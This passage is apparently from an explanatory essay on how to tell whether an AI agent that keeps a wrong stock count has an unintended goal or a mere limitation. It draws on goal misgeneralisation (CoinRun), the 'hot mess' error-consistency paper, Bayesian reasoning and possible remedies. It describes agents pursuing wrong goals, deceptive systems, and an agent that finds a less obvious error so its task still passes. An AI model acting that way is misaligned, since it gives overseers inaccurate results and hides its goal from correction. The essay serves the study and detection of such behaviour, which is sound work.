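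These methods don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the researchers supply the planner, and the inferences can be less accurate if they supply the wrong one. In a puzzle about spelling words with blocks, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program identified the right goal 87% of the time after seeing three quarters of the moves. When the agent searched by a different rule from the one the program assumed, accuracy fell to 43%. In a puzzle involving keys, however, a mismatch that made the agent a better planner raised accuracy from 73% to 90%. The program also had to choose among only 3 to 20 goals that the researchers had listed in advance, and nobody has such a list for a language model.

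For language models, this means measuring how often a model misses an error when nothing depends on it, and using that rate as the baseline. Suppose a model keeps 76 in 8 of 10 conversations. It may have a goal and keep 76 in 95% of conversations, or it may have no goal and keep 76 only when it misses the error. If an observer assumes that the model misses such errors 5% of the time, the result is about 47 million times more likely if the model has the goal. If neutral conversations show that it misses them 75% of the time, the same result is nearly four times more likely if it doesn't.

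How much a failure to revise reveals about an agent's goals also depends on the error. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses how an observer can infer how someone weighs one kind of mistake against another from their yes/no decisions. It finds that this is easier when the decisions are more uncertain, and that it can work even if the person doesn't decide optimally. An agent reveals nothing about its goals by keeping 76 when 76 is obviously right, but it reveals much more if it keeps numbers it considers somewhat unlikely.

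With the scoring from the section on accuracy stakes, an experimenter could even estimate how much a conclusion is worth to the model. Let p be the probability the model gives to 76, with 60 as the only alternative, and let V be the value of finishing the task. Keeping 76 earns V + p − (1 − p)L on average, and changing to 60 earns (1 − p) − pL. If the model switches at p*, the two are equal there, so

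V = (1 − 2p*) × (1 + L)

A model whose only goal is the right count switches at p* = 0.5, so V = 0. If L is 5 and the model keeps wrong numbers until p falls to 0.3, V is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points. The calculation works only if the token probabilities are calibrated and the model responds to points, and many models barely respond to them.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A system can also reason well while pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this goal misgeneralisation if it appears when conditions change after training. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the system stops doing anything sensible.

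In a well-known experiment, researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. It had apparently learned to go right, which had always earned the same reward as going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result.

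To call this a goal, Langosco and colleagues need a way to rule out that the agent wants nothing and only repeats movements. They compare two explanations of its path τ through the level:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first formula gives the probability of the path if the agent pursues some reward function R. The second gives its probability if the agent is a "device" d that follows fixed rules without optimising anything. η is the prior probability of each reward function or device. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new conditions and p_agt is on average larger than p_dev. The comparison addresses the possibility that a model has neither 76 nor the truth as a goal, but it relies on assumptions. For example, a popular choice for p(τ | R) makes paths with more reward exponentially more likely, which assumes that the agent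 plans fairly well.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes two ways an AI system can learn a wrong goal, and either could happen to the stock agent. With goal misspecification, the developer rewards the wrong thing, for example by rewarding every finished task without checking the count. With goal misgeneralisation, the developer rewards only correct counts, but in every training task the correct count also happens to finish the task. An agent that learned to finish tasks would earn the same reward as one that learned to count correctly. Reversing the threshold shows which goal the agent learned, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

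This also limits what a developer can learn from training records. Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns behaviour alone, so also knowing what a system was rewarded for can help an observer choose between readings. But this knowledge isn't conclusive, because the CoinRun agent was rewarded for getting the coin and went to the end of the level instead.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

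A goal should push a model's answers in the same direction each time, whereas confusion may scatter them. Hägele and colleagues use this idea to ask how AI systems will fail as they take on harder tasks. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, such as a tendency to choose one particular wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. Error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance.

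Suppose two models each give the right count of 60 in one run out of ten. In the other nine runs, one model always answers 76 and the other gives nine different wrong numbers. The example below uses the Brier version of the split, one of three that Hägele and colleagues tried. This version treats each answer as a list with a 1 for the number chosen and a 0 for every other number, then adds up the squared differences between lists.

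| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine answers of 76 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 10% |
| Nine different wrong answers | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 50% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, and some of these models on programming tasks. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions, including across attempts at the same question. It didn't consistently rise or fall with model size. They conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are likely to be inconsistent and not to correspond to "pursuit of any stable goal".

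A high share of variance in a model's errors is some evidence against a motive for one particular answer, because a model that wanted 76 should keep arriving at 76. A high share of bias is much weaker evidence for a motive, because a model that always misreads the 20 pencils sold as a delivery will also make the same error every time. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM similarly argues that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a lack of propensity. He adds that the paper's incoherence measure is a ratio, so a system that almost never fails can still score as highly incoherent.

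Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that a system whose rare failures are inconsistent is still in a better position, because any unintended goal would vary between runs. He also said that a deceptive system would fail consistently, so the measure doesn't ignore that case. Another reply on behalf of the paper conceded that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. That name fits because the paper measured how much errors agree across runs, which doesn't establish why they agree.

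The measure can also miss a goal that depends on the context. Suppose an agent always answers 76 when a stock above 70 finishes the task, and always answers 60 when a stock below 70 does. If an experimenter pooled the runs, half would be right and half wrong, bias² and variance would both be 0.5, and error-incoherence would be 50%. The agent would look as erratic as the model with nine different wrong answers. Experimenters should therefore calculate the split separately for each direction of the stakes. An error that is consistent within each direction but changes between them is a better sign of a motive than one that never changes.

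### How much evidence a failure to revise provides

Bayes' rule shows how far a single failure should move an observer. Suppose the observer starts with a 10% probability that the agent has a goal of finishing its task whatever the true count. With the goal, the agent would keep 76 after a request to check 90% of the time. Without it, the agent would still keep 76 60% of the time, because of limited ability or habit. If it keeps 76, then

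P(goal | kept) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 0.14

The probability rises only from 10% to 14% because models without any goal so often keep a wrong answer. The 60% rate may be too low for some systems, since the models Tsui tested failed to correct more than 80% of the errors in their own solutions to grade-school problems. With a rate of 80%, the probability rises only to 11%.

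A test of conclusion stakes can provide much stronger evidence. Suppose the test finds a significant asymmetry 70% of the time if the goal exists and 5% of the time if it doesn't. A positive result is then 14 times as likely if the goal exists, and it raises the probability that the goal exists to about 70%.

That figure depends on the assumption that ability doesn't vary with the direction of the stakes. Suppose that, even without a goal, there is a 20% chance that the threshold sentence changes what the model believes about the stock, and that such a change produces an asymmetry as often as a goal would. The chance of a positive result without a goal is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.18, so the result is only about four times as likely with a goal.

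| Evidence | Probability of the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| The agent keeps 76 | 14% |
| It also shows an asymmetry | 70% |
| The same, with a 20% chance that the threshold shifts its beliefs | 39% |
| The asymmetry appears in two tests that share this weakness | 45% |
| It keeps 76 but shows no asymmetry, without that weakness | 5% |

A control that removes a rival explanation can be worth more than a second positive result. In the fifth row, repeating the test adds little because a threshold that misleads the model once will probably mislead it again. If the observer instead checks the model's stock estimates under both thresholds, and the check lowers the 20% to 2%, the probability after one positive test rises from 39% to 65%.

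The prior probability matters too. With a prior of 1%, the same evidence as in the third row gives 17.5%, and with a prior of 50% it gives 95%. Two observers can therefore agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether the model has the goal. A developer who knows that training rewarded finished tasks regardless of the count has reason to choose a higher prior than someone who knows that it rewarded only correct counts.

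### The cost of each mistake

An observer can read a goal into a limitation, or excuse a goal as a limitation. Let F be the cost of acting against a goal that doesn't exist, and M the cost of leaving a real one alone. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of the goal is greater than

F / (F + M)

Suppose M is 20. Running one more experiment, with F = 1, is worthwhile when the probability is above about 5%, while withdrawing and retraining the agent, with F = 10, is worthwhile only above 33%. For an agent that has merely kept 76, the probability is 14%, which justifies further tests but not retraining. The right size for M depends on what the agent controls, because an unwanted habit of closing tasks early matters more in a hospital pharmacy than in a pencil shop.

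Langosco and colleagues suggest that a wrong goal may be more dangerous than incompetence. A system that loses its abilities in new conditions can cause accidents, but one that keeps them can use them to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. This is a reason to set M high for capable systems, although it doesn't make goals more probable. An observer who raises the probability because the consequences would be serious counts the same concern twice.

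A developer who mistakes a limitation for a goal will choose the wrong fix. They might penalise the model for defending wrong answers, although it can't tell which of its answers are wrong. In the experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues, such penalties mostly turned errors into abstentions. A model that misreads a sale as a delivery would still misread it, and would decline more questions it could have answered. The developer would also look for the supposed goal where it has no effect.

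Mistaking a bad goal for a limitation can make the problem worse, because the developer will then add ability. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with one component that predicts outcomes and another that evaluates them. If the second component is biased, improving the first makes the system plan more competently towards the wrong outcome. With a calculator, the stock agent would know that 5 × 16 is 80. But if its goal were to finish the task, it could use that knowledge to find a less obvious error that also puts the stock above 70.

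The remedy for a wrong goal depends on how the agent acquired it. If the developer rewarded finished tasks, the developer has to change the reward. If the developer rewarded correct counts and the agent learned to finish tasks because the two always went together, the developer can add training tasks in which the right count leaves the task unfinished. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour when the coin was not in its usual place.

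Averaging several answers is another remedy, suited to inconsistent errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. Averaging would therefore help a model that gets 60 in four runs out of ten and gives scattered answers in the rest. It would not help one that answers 76 nine times out of ten, whether because of a goal or a consistent misreading.

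A developer who can't yet tell the causes apart can have separate software recompute the stock before the agent closes a task. This corrects the count whatever the cause, but it leaves any goal in place, and the goal may affect decisions that the software doesn't check. So the developer should record how often the software corrects the agent's count when the wrong count would finish the task, and how often when it wouldn't. If the corrections are concentrated in the first group, after allowing for how often each kind of error arises, that is new evidence of a goal from ordinary use.
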